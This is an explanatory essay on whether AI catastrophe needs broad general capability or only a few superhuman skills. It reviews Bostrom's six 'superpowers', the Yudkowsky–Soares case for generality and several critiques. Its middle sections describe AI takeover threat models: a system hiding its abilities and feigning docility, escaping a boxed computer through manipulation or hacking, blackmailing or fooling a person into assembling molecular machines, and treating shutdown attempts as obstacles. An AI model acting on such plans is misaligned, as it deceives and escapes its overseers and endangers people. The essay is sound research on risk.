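# Whether catastrophic AI requires general capability or only a few superhuman competencies

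## Terms needed to state the question

Researchers who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often describe the dangerous system as a "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word common, defined it as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". A system could be far better than people at a handful of things, some of them very dangerous, and still fall well short of this definition. People disagree about whether a system would need such broad ability to cause a catastrophe, or whether a few superhuman skills such as hacking, persuasion or AI research would be enough.

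One hypothetical AI system, the generalist, is moderately better than a good professional at every kind of mental work, including drafting contracts, planning experiments, writing software and negotiating. Another, the specialist, is far better than anyone alive at breaking into computer networks and talking people into things, but poor at everything else. It mismanages a small budget and loses track of any plan that runs for more than a few days.

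Either the specialist or the generalist could be more dangerous. The specialist could get past defenses that no human attacker can, and doing so a few times may be enough to cause a disaster. The generalist could get past fewer of them, but it could work out what to do next and recover when something went wrong. Which is more dangerous depends on what a particular disaster requires, who supplies the rest of the plan, and whether the specialist would stay a specialist for long.

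### Competencies and profiles

A competency is skill at one broad kind of task, such as hacking or persuasion, that testers can measure separately from other skills. The boundaries between competencies are drawn partly for convenience. Hacking, for example, could be split into finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and moving unnoticed through a network, and a system might be good at one of these and bad at another.

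Competencies are skills at particular tasks, such as hacking, and differ from the mental faculties that psychologists study. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. A skilled hacker uses most of them. People debating catastrophe usually count tasks rather than faculties, because a successful attack brings down a network whatever mix of faculties the attacker used.

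A capability profile lists a system's level in each competency. Burnell and colleagues propose a similar profile for faculties. They would give the same tests to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then record the share of people the system beats in each faculty. A profile is jagged when it is superhuman in some competencies and below human level in others. The specialist has a jagged profile, and a chess program has an extreme one. Broader systems are also uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, described leading systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image.

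Averaging an AI's competencies into one number does not measure how dangerous it is, and the choice of average can change which of two profiles ranks higher. Suppose a generalist and a specialist are scored from 0 to 10 on hacking, persuasion, planning, scientific research and engineering. The generalist scores 6 in each, while the specialist scores 10 in hacking and persuasion and 2 in the other three. The generalist leads on a plain average, by 6 to 5.2. If hacking and persuasion each get 30 per cent of the weight and the other three share the rest equally, the specialist leads by 6.8 to 6. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so gives low ones more influence, puts the specialist at about 3.8 and leaves the generalist at 6. A ranking holds under every choice of weights only when one profile scores at least as high as the other in every competency. *Artificial Intelligence as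 Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues more generally that for any formula that yields an overall score, some other formula is about as plausible and yields a very different one.

### General capability

General capability is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones that developers did not build or train the system to do. Breadth and level can vary separately, so a system can be broad but mediocre. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) includes both in its standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Some systems count as broad only under a loose definition. Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" for any system that can perform a variety of tasks. They include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can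 adapt such models to several kinds of problem, but it is not general in the way the imagined system is.

Breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews a scheme by Morris and colleagues with two levels, narrow and general, and a reply by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no sharp break on the scale, because every intelligent system, including humans, can reach its goals only in some environments.

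The words "including new ones" matter too, because a system's ability to learn tasks differs from its ability to perform them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, complains that the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI conflates the two. A system that does three things well today and can learn a fourth in an afternoon has more general capability than its current scores suggest.

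### Catastrophe and takeover

Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Catastrophe means takeover, or comparably large harm that people cause with AI. For scale, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order.

California's law on the most advanced AI models sets a much lower threshold. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it defines a "catastrophic risk" as a material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One well-developed competency might be enough to meet this threshold, but that would not mean it could kill millions. Some disagreements over whether narrow AI can be "catastrophic" are about where to set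 the threshold.

Takeover also differs in kind from an ordinary accident, because AI systems that sought power would work against the people trying to contain them. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates such active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because competitors are doing the same. A passive handover becomes takeover only if people want the decisions back and the AI systems keep them. It is also not takeover if AI disrupts people's affairs so badly that they lose control without any AI system gaining it, a possibility that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out.

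Disasters that people cause with AI need separate treatment because they require less of the AI. When a terrorist group uses AI to develop a pathogen, the group provides the aim, money, laboratory and patience, and the AI system has to provide only what the group lacks. AI systems attempting a takeover have to provide everything themselves, or get it from people who would refuse if they understood. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes a similar distinction, arguing that loss of control depends on AGI, while a bioweapon or a damaging cyberattack needs only a model with expertise in one dangerous domain. Carlsmith would disagree about loss of control, because he thinks AI systems could pose a threat of takeover worth taking seriously without meeting the usual standards for AGI.

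Some cases are mixed. Bengio and colleagues note that a person might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control. The result is takeover if AI systems end up in charge, even if a person started it. If a small group of people ends up in charge, with AI systems carrying out their orders, people have caused the catastrophe.

### Superhuman compared with whom?

A "superhuman" hacker could be better than the best single expert, better than a well-run organisation, or better than everyone else in the world put together. Writers on AI risk use all of these standards. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with individuals, but caution that even a score in the 99th percentile of their sample would call for further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures everything that people can do. Carlsmith's standard is a system that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that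 confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Bostrom sets a far higher standard for "superpowers", the competencies he thinks most useful for taking control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, they must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

The gap between these standards depends on the competency. In chess, a thousand people conferring play little better than the best of them, so a program that beats the champion will beat more or less any group of players. But in computer security, a large agency has hundreds of specialists who divide up the work, and a system that outclasses any one of them may still lose to the agency. Developers can narrow this gap by running many copies of a system, since a thousand copies of a slightly superhuman expert may amount to an organisation when the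 work is easy to divide.

The civilisation standard also shifts because, as Carlsmith remarks, the cognitive abilities of human civilisation change over time. Defenders who have their own AI systems are part of the civilisation that an attacking system must exceed. Experiments, by contrast, tend to compare AI systems with individual people. A test in which an AI system out-argues individual volunteers does not directly measure how it would fare against a political party.

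### Necessary, sufficient and the minimal set

The sentence "general capability is what makes AI dangerous" can mean that general capability is necessary for an AI catastrophe, or that it is sufficient, so that AI systems with enough of it could cause one. Neither claim implies the other. Someone who thinks the specialist could end civilisation denies that general capability is necessary, but may still believe the generalist could do it too. It is also possible to deny sufficiency, because one expects police, armies and rival AI systems to stop the generalist, and still believe that any less general system would fail too.

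General capability can be "sufficient" for catastrophe only in a limited sense. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for severe loss of control: AI systems have the capabilities, they have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. No amount of capability guarantees the other two conditions, so the claim worth debating is that general capability meets the first and thereby makes a catastrophe possible. Even for that condition, Carlsmith had yet to hear of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for the risk, and he doubted that one exists.

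The minimal set for a given catastrophe is the smallest group of competencies, each at a stated level, that makes the catastrophe possible. Hacking and persuasion, for example, can be a minimal set only if the required level of each is specified. If the set requires level *mᵢ* of each competency *i*, a system reaches it when its own level *cᵢ* ≥ *mᵢ* for every competency in the set. The system's other competencies don't affect whether it reaches the set, so an average across its whole profile is misleading.

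If a catastrophe requires a score of 9 in both hacking and persuasion, the specialist, with 10 in both, passes and the generalist fails. If it also requires 5 in planning, both fail. If it instead requires 5 in everything and nothing higher, only the generalist passes.

A catastrophe may have several minimal sets of competencies, since there may be several routes to it. General capability is necessary if every set covers nearly the whole range of tasks, and unnecessary if any set contains only a few competencies. The sets also depend on the world around the system. An AI system that already runs part of a power grid needs less hacking skill to shut it down than one that has to break in.

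Nobody has established a minimal set of capabilities for takeover. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree on which combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require. Their non-exhaustive list of candidates includes deception, persuasion, evading oversight, inferring what people believe and want, recognizing when it is being tested, self-replication, and "agentic capabilities", which cover making and carrying out plans, using a wide variety of tools, and reaching long-term goals despite obstacles. Agentic capabilities are hard to distinguish from general capability, so a list with few entries can still include something close to general capability.

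### Three ways of coming together

If a takeover needs five competencies, a system that has two of them is more worrying when the other three are likely to appear as well. Competencies may "come together" in three senses, and an argument that holds for one sense can fail for the others.

Competencies are correlated when they tend to be high or low together across AI systems. There can be exceptions, and improving one competency need not improve another. People's scores on different mental tests correlate in this way, and psychologists summarise the correlation with a statistical factor called the g factor. If the same holds for AI systems, specialists that excel at only a few competencies are rare but possible.

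Competencies may also share one underlying cause, an ability inside the system that they all depend on. Training the heart, for example, makes a person better at running, swimming and cycling, and even at a sport they have never tried. Correlation between competencies does not prove that they share such an ability. The hotel's beds and breakfasts both reflect how much the owner spends, but the owner buys them separately. An AI developer might likewise use one large budget to train many competencies one by one. If the competencies did share an underlying ability, developers would struggle to build the specialist, or to remove hacking from the generalist without damaging its other competencies.

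Finally, competencies are convertible when a system can use one to obtain others. Someone who reads well, for example, can learn bookkeeping or plumbing from books. *Superintelligence 8* describes how a system with strong AI research skills might build social skills for itself. If each improvement also made the system better at AI research, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster.

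Conversion can also work through other people. In the online discussion *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, one reader suggested that an AI system with superhuman persuasion could get human researchers to help it, and that hacking could bring in the money to pay for such help. Such a system would at first rely on other people for a competency it lacks. Either way, conversion takes time and resources, and opponents may notice. But even if AI systems had jagged profiles, with no correlation between competencies, they could still be dangerous if the right competency converted quickly.

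### The positions

Defenders of generality hold that the worst catastrophes, especially takeover, require AI that does well at nearly all tasks, while defenders of a short list hold that a few superhuman competencies are enough, however the AI performs at other tasks. Some critics deny that general intelligence is a single thing that a system could keep gaining. The writer Kevin Kelly and the psychologist Steven Pinker see many separate abilities, and the AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun hold that every mind is specialised. Chollet supports this view with the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method outperforms the others on average over all possible problems.

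## Bostrom's list of cognitive superpowers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether a superintelligent program that wanted to take control of the world could do it. Much of the book depends on the answer. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, cites the chapter for the premise that such a system could take control of every resource on Earth, including people.

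Bostrom lists six tasks that matter in a struggle for control, with the skills that each requires. A system that "sufficiently excels" at one of them has the corresponding superpower. He uses this list instead of a single measure of intelligence because nobody has the data to interpret such a measure for machines. IQ scores are informative about people because researchers know how they relate to success at school and at work. If an AI system somehow had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do. It might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve test questions and little else.

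### The six entries

Intelligence amplification means making minds more capable, including the system's own. It requires skill in AI programming, research on enhancing cognition, and developing "social epistemology", or how groups arrive at accurate beliefs. A system would use it to bootstrap itself to higher intelligence.

Strategizing covers planning, forecasting, setting priorities and working out which actions are most likely to achieve a distant goal. An AI attempting a takeover would need it for any plan with many steps, and for beating opponents who are also planning.

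Social manipulation requires good models of how people think and skill in rhetoric and persuasion. A system with this ability could recruit human supporters or persuade a government to take a course of action. A "boxed" system, which its developers keep on an isolated computer, could persuade its gatekeepers to let it out.

Hacking, the skill of finding and exploiting security flaws, is another way for an AI to escape confinement without anyone's consent. Bostrom also expects an AI with this skill to seize computing power over the internet, steal money, and hijack infrastructure or military robots.

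Technology research is the design and modelling of advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, and of paths for developing them. A system with this superpower could develop weapons, surveillance and automated space colonisation. Bostrom adds in a note that where modelling cannot replace physical experiments, the system's advantage depends on its access to a laboratory.

Economic productivity is the vaguest entry. It covers any skills that let a system earn money through intellectual work, which it can then use to buy influence, services and hardware.

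The entries differ greatly in breadth. Hacking is a fairly narrow competency, while economic productivity covers a large part of the labour market. Bostrom notes that a narrow system earning its owners several billion dollars a year would make only about a ten-thousandth of what the rest of the world economy does. To raise world output substantially, a system would have to be competent in many domains. Economic productivity is therefore something close to general capability, even though it is only one of the six entries.

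Bostrom seems to have chosen the six superpowers because they would be useful to almost any ambitious agent. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, notes "striking parallels" between the superpowers and what Bostrom calls instrumental values, the intermediate goals that help with nearly any final goal. For example, intelligence amplification matches the goal of cognitive enhancement, and technology research matches technological perfection. The parallel helps explain why an AI system would want these competencies, but it does not establish that a takeover needs all six.

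### Why intelligence amplification comes first

Intelligence amplification matters most in Bostrom's account because a system that is good at it can become better at everything else on the list. Skill at hacking, by comparison, can get a system money, computers or control of a robot. Bostrom describes a "seed AI" as the early program from which a superintelligence would grow, and he says its most essential trait, apart from being easy to improve, is skill at amplifying its own intelligence. Short versions of the list often leave this ability out and start with hacking or persuasion, which are easier to picture as weapons. This omission makes the other five look like abilities that a system must have from the start.

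In November 2014, an online reading group led by the researcher Katja Grace discussed this chapter of the book. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader suggested that a self-improving system might lose its acquired knowledge each time it redesigned its own architecture. It would then be more efficient for the system to learn only what it needed for amplification until the design settled, and to pick up other skills afterwards. For a while, such a system would be much better at some things than others. The reader also thought that the later learning might be slow, because books do not contain the sensitive technical and military knowledge that some superpowers require, and that a competing project could take off in the meantime.

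### How strong a superpower has to be

Bostrom defines superpowers by comparing the AI with other agents. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the AI must outdo the rest of civilisation combined. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, its skill need only be high compared with that of strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence, or computer security experts. The reading group guide applies the stricter test to all six.

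Under the strict test, a system would have the intelligence amplification superpower only if it outperformed all AI companies, university laboratories and rival AI systems combined by a wide margin, so even the best AI researcher in the world would fall far short.

Bostrom concludes that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any time. This is true under the strict test, since two agents cannot each exceed a total that includes the other. It does not follow if the comparison for hacking is only with human experts, because two rival AI systems could both outclass them. In a note, he allows an extended sense in which two AI systems each have a superpower relative to human civilisation alone.

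The definition suits Bostrom's interest in a single winner. If AI systems take decades to get from human level to superintelligence, competitors can keep up, and perhaps nobody ever holds a superpower in the strict sense. If it takes days or months, the leading project may get far enough ahead to dominate the world. But the definition is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. People could cause a catastrophe with a system that can break into most of the world's hospitals and banks, even though it might have no superpower in the strict sense.

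### Direct and indirect reach

According to Bostrom, a system with one superpower may be able to get the others. Intelligence amplification is the obvious case. He thinks strategizing might work too, because a system could devise a plan that got human programmers and researchers to focus on improving it. He later says that strategizing and social manipulation together could yield the full set. This combination is more convincing than strategizing alone, since a plan that relies on other people's work usually requires persuading them.

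This claim relies on chapter 3, where Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster; at ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence is vastly smarter than a human mind but not necessarily faster. The three forms differ in direct reach, meaning what they can do with the abilities they already have. Speed helps most with tasks that require many steps in sequence, while having many minds helps most with work that can be divided into parts. Some problems may be solvable only by a quality superintelligence.

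*Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's guide to chapter 3, says that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so all three can indirectly carry out the same tasks. Chapter 6 extends the idea to separate skills. Bostrom warns against picturing a superintelligence as a clever nerd who is good at calculation but hopeless with people. He writes that a seed AI might well start out like that, but with enough skill at intelligence amplification it could develop empathy and political acumen as it needed them.

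However, indirect reach is easy to have. Bostrom points out that human intelligence today has the same indirect reach as all three forms of superintelligence, provided that people can eventually build some kind of superintelligence. But any of the three could create the others sooner than people could create any of them. A system may need anywhere from a week to a century to acquire a competency that is within its indirect reach. An agent that has to overcome opponents may not have that long, although one with no rivals can wait.

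### The four phases of a takeover

Bostrom's scenario begins with a pre-criticality phase, in which scientists build a seed AI and do most of the work of improving it. The AI does not yet have any of the superpowers.

In the second phase, recursive self-improvement, the seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, which leads to an intelligence explosion. The system acquires the intelligence amplification superpower and uses it to develop the other five. By the end of this phase it is "strongly superintelligent", by which Bostrom means vastly more intelligent than present-day humanity combined.

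In the third phase, covert preparation, the system uses strategizing to make a long-term plan, which may include hiding its abilities and pretending to be docile. If it is on an isolated computer, it gets out by social manipulation or hacking. It can then take control of automated laboratories by hacking, recruit human helpers by persuasion, or buy services with money it has made. Bostrom's diagram of the phases puts economic productivity in brackets, which suggests that the plan could work without it.

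During the last phase, overt implementation, the system no longer needs secrecy. It may begin with a strike that kills humanity, using a weapon it designed with its technology research superpower and spread around the world in advance. It might instead hijack political processes or hack into existing weapons, which would require no new technology but might be slower. Or it might ignore people and destroy their habitat by covering the Earth's surface with solar panels and reactors.

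The second phase is the crucial one for the question of generality. Everything that happens to humanity comes later, when the system already has all six superpowers. Bostrom's scenario is therefore one in which a narrow start leads to a takeover by a generalist, and it depends on the conversion in the middle. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, collects early doubts about that step. The economist Robin Hanson regards intelligence as a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". Grace questioned the assumption that extra effort brings faster progress. Bostrom models the growth of intelligence as

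rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. A system that works on itself adds effort. But taking funding as a rough measure of effort, Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between how much a technology receives and how fast it then advances.

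A scenario that Bostrom borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky requires far less. An AI system works out how to design proteins that do specific jobs and emails the corresponding DNA sequences to commercial laboratories. It pays, blackmails or fools someone it finds online into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which the system uses to build more sophisticated ones until it has advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom observes that only the protein design and the later engineering require a superpower, which in both cases is technology research. Deceiving one gullible person and thinking up the plan take no more than human intelligence. The minimal set for this scenario is therefore one competency at a superhuman level and two or three at an ordinary human level, assuming the system starts with internet access. The specialist would still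 fail because it loses track of any plan after a few days.

Some members of the reading group thought the biology was unnecessary. One argued in the comments on *Superintelligence 8* that modern supply chains already divide work among firms that do not ask what a part is for, so a system with engineering, planning and persuasion skills could order what it wanted and pay in advance. Another expected the protein design to take so much computation that a different method of assembly might need fewer resources. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) objects to relying on any one detailed story, because critics can rightly reply that each added detail makes it less likely. He prefers to ask how many separate routes could end in catastrophe. Bostrom also warns readers not to fixate on the details, since a superintelligence would probably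 find a better plan than any people can think of.

### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

Bostrom uses the wise-singleton sustainability threshold to describe how much capability a system would need if it faced no intelligent opposition. A set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if, under that condition, a wise singleton with those capabilities could colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. Bostrom defines a singleton as an internally coordinated political structure with no external opponents. It is wise if it is patient and careful about existential risks, which are those that could permanently end its prospects.

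Bostrom thinks the threshold is low. The singleton only needs to be able to learn how to build starships without dying out first. Humanity today would meet the threshold if it were united and patient, because it could put off dangerous technologies while it improved its education, information technology and decision-making. Bostrom suggests that humans may have met it 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire. A few narrow strengths could therefore be enough, so long as the system has some way to act on the world and start developing technology. Where there are people, he adds, an ordinary screen would do, since the system could use it to instruct a human accomplice.

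One reader in the 2014 group objected that people of 20,000 years ago were closer to chimpanzees in what they could do than to humans with modern technology. The reader attributed humanity's later rise to accumulated culture, because intelligence had changed little. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. They disagreed partly about whether to count what people could do or how far they had spread. Bostrom's claim is about what early humans could eventually have achieved, and he accepts that there was no realistic chance of a singleton forming then.

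The threshold gives less support than it may seem to for the view that a few competencies are enough. It leaves out intelligent opposition, which is most of what makes a takeover hard. Bostrom also defines the singleton as patient, coordinated and sensible about risk, whatever its other capabilities. A system that is brilliant at chemistry but careless about its own survival could have the required capabilities and still destroy itself. Bostrom does not treat the threshold as a test for takeover, and he ends the chapter by stressing that an agent's effective power also depends on the capabilities of its competitors.

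### General intelligence or uneven skills?

The book is not entirely consistent about whether the danger needs general intelligence. In 1997, Bostrom defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human brains in fields "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills", according to the online encyclopedia entry *Superintelligence* by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala. His definition in the 2014 book, which covers "virtually all domains of interest", is just as broad. In chapter 3 he writes that specialised systems will have many uses, but that further "profound issues" arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence to replace people across the board. He begins chapter 6 by attributing humanity's dominance to a slightly expanded set of faculties compared with other animals, a comparison that the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes.

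Alongside his broad definition of superintelligence, Bostrom mentions domain-specific superintelligence, such as an "engineering superintelligence" that vastly outperforms the best human engineers. *AI as IA* (2025) separates the two ideas more sharply, because superintelligence in the strict sense entails AGI and the domain-specific kind does not. In Chapter 6, Bostrom gives two examples of uneven superpowers. A very large collective of human-like minds might have the economic productivity superpower but not the strategizing one. An engineering AI might have the technology research superpower but no skills in other areas, particularly if excellence in one field, such as molecular design, were enough to produce an overwhelmingly superior technology.

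He qualifies the second example by saying that an engineering AI might need many other faculties to interpret what its users want, predict how a design will behave outside the laboratory, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials. More generally, he thinks that building a machine with any one superpower appears to be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with human-level general intelligence. He says it is "not clear" whether a system could hold some superpowers for long without acquiring the rest.

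The passages are easiest to reconcile if uneven skills are a stage of development. A system might begin with a few strong skills, use them to acquire the ones it lacks, and become general before it takes over. It would then need general capability for the takeover but not at the start. This reading does not cover the engineering AI, which could remain a specialist and still give an overwhelming technology to the people who control it. In that case people would supply the strategy, and any catastrophe would be one they caused with AI.

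In her summary in *Superintelligence 8*, Grace favors the view that AI agents might have very different skill profiles. The reader who had suggested that persuasion or hacking could bring in outside help agreed that intelligence amplification seemed the most important superpower, but thought that other superpowers could start a takeoff with only ordinary human strategy. This reader could picture superhuman strategizing only as superhuman skill at more specific things. Another reader suspected that superhuman manipulation might require so much understanding of people that any system capable of it would essentially be an AGI.

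The group's most concrete example was an AI system that could only trade shares. One member feared that it might make trillions of dollars, far more than hedge funds do, which would disrupt the economy and give its owners the means to develop more general AI. Another predicted that the world would close the stock markets before letting a single trader become so dominant. A third thought the system might earn some billions by trading, but would have to buy and run companies to earn more.

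## The case that general capability is what makes AI dangerous

Bostrom left open whether an AI system could have some superpowers for long without acquiring the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, doubt that it could. They think hacking, persuasion and weapons design all draw on a broad ability to learn how things work and make plans, so a system with enough of that ability would soon have every competency a takeover needs. On this view, an AI with only a few superhuman competencies is unlikely, and people should worry about general systems, whose capability can keep rising.

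### People and other animals

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), starts from a contrast between humans and other animals. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface, but people have travelled faster and deeper in machines they designed. Human ancestors rarely had to engineer anything harder than a spear, so natural selection cannot have given them an instinct for building submarines, rocketry or contract law. People must do all of these with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

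Yudkowsky's essay *General intelligence* says humans differ from other animals in how widely they can learn. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, whereas a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two species share most of their DNA. Yudkowsky infers that a limited set of changes, perhaps better mental algorithms as well as more brain tissue, let people learn many kinds of tasks that evolution never prepared them for.

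The changes could help with so many tasks only if the tasks have something in common. Yudkowsky imagines an ancient Greek who sees no similarity between fighting with a spear and working at a forge. Somebody who knew about the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, would notice that both involve correcting movement errors as they happen. He concludes that people tend to underestimate how much different tasks share because they can't see the shared mental work. He admits, though, that arguing about people's psychology is no substitute for data.

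The supplement illustrates general learning with two people who have just moved to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been and find a way round traffic. She could also use what she has learned to lay out the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging how general a mind is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

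In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares guesses that some team will eventually build an AI system that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so threatens the whole world more or less by itself. The system would probably not need explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as people reached the moon without having evolved specifically to build rockets.

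None of this depends on the g factor, which summarises differences among people, whereas Yudkowsky wants to explain the difference between people and chimpanzees. He says that somebody trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not why some pigeons fly better than others. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), MIRI sees no obvious reason to expect a single number as informative as g for AI, and expects general systems to specialise in some domains and neglect others. One can therefore accept the comparison with animals and still expect AI systems to have somewhat uneven abilities.

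Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that human intelligence has limits and that generality comes in degrees. People cannot match the best chess programs, and nobody has a mature formal theory of what makes one mind more general than another. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another part of the supplement, they agree that intelligence consists of many skills but add that the skills overlap substantially. It may be impossible to say which of two sisters is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but the comparison is easier if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. Yudkowsky also used the contrast with chimpanzees in his reply to Chollet, who holds that every mind is specialised.

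### Why did bigger brains not help earlier animals?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014) thinks Bostrom draws the wrong lesson from evolution, because brains grew far more in the long period before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to people as people stand to mice. Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant compared with a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain but does not rule over mice. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises the related problem that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a sample of one, so it would help to look at other pairs of species that differ in intelligence.

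Yudkowsky answers that brain size is a poor measure of what changed. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run, so natural selection enlarges brains only when the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs that burden. *New report*, his announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treats the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that each addition had become more useful, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. Earlier growth would then have brought less benefit because the wiring was worse. This is a plausible answer to Davis, but it makes the comparison harder to apply to AI. Nobody knows which improvement in wiring mattered, so there is no way to check whether an AI system has gone through the equivalent.

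MIRI replies to Davis that AI could have a much larger advantage over humans than an elephant has over a mouse. Bostrom thinks a millionfold speedup over the human brain is physically possible, because computer hardware can pass signals much faster than neurons. Davis had objected that a faster machine only saves time, since a slower one could eventually do the same work. But at a million times human speed, a group of AIs working as scientists would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day.

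Saving time matters a great deal in a conflict because the slower side may lose before it has worked out what to do. But MIRI's figures cover only thinking. It concedes that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than the thinking, and people could see it being built. The reply also relies on the speed of computers, not on evolution, so it does little to support the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence.

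### Intelligence or culture?

In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman explains human dominance differently. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave them much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than any rise in innate intelligence. The same is almost certainly true of the industrial revolution. If so, a mind somewhat better than a human one need not be much more powerful.

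In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) gives culture and biology about equal credit. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but nobody around them could teach it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asked why Bostrom credits general intelligence and not a specific improvement in storing and passing on information. That would be a much narrower ability, and an AI system might have it to an extreme degree through faster communication, larger memory and better retrieval.

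Chapman is right about when the largest gains in human power came, though he overstates the weakness of early humans, who settled most of the planet with Stone Age tools. Human brains have changed little in the last 20,000 years, while human power has grown enormously, so individual intelligence alone cannot explain the growth. Culture alone cannot explain it either, since chimpanzees raised among people do not learn algebra. The two causes also reinforce each other, because a group with more to teach favours good learners, who leave the next generation more to learn.

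In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts that cultural learning made civilisation possible, and he counts this as a reason for concern. He sees little reason to think that people learn from others as well as any mind could. AI systems can copy themselves with all their skills, and the copies can share what they learn. They could surpass people at learning from each other by more than people surpass chimpanzees.

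The objection from culture therefore changes which kind of system would be dangerous more than it removes the danger. A single brilliant program on an isolated computer resembles a Stone Age genius, except that its developers may have trained it on much of what people have written. A large population of AI systems that build on one another's work would be closer to a civilisation. It would still lack the factories and unwritten know-how that people have accumulated, and might take years to acquire them. In his essay, Soares mentions the objection but declines to argue against it.

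### Opponents who adapt

People would try to stop a takeover, and they would change their methods when one failed. Suppose an AI system can break into any computer. Its opponents disconnect the important machines and send messages by courier, so it needs to deceive or bribe the couriers. If it manages that, they may change the couriers, cut its electricity or start a rumour that turns its human helpers against it. Its developers cannot have trained it for each of these obstacles, because its opponents had not thought of them yet, so it has to understand each new situation and work out how to respond.

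Soares makes a more general version of this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Long real-world tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project, keep running into surprises. To finish them reliably, a system has to work out what has gone wrong, get around it and return to its original target. Soares calls such a system a "robust generalist wrench-remover", where the wrenches are the obstacles that disrupt its plans. If people tried to shut the system down, they would be another obstacle for it to get around.

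Small gaps in a system's abilities can make a long plan likely to fail. Suppose a plan meets 20 obstacles of random kinds, and failing at any of them ends it. A system that can handle 90 per cent of all kinds of obstacle succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. One that can handle 99 per cent succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. Intelligent opponents reduce the first system's chances further, because they look for obstacles it cannot handle and put those in its way. In practice, a failure might not end the plan, but recovering from it also takes the ability to handle many kinds of obstacle.

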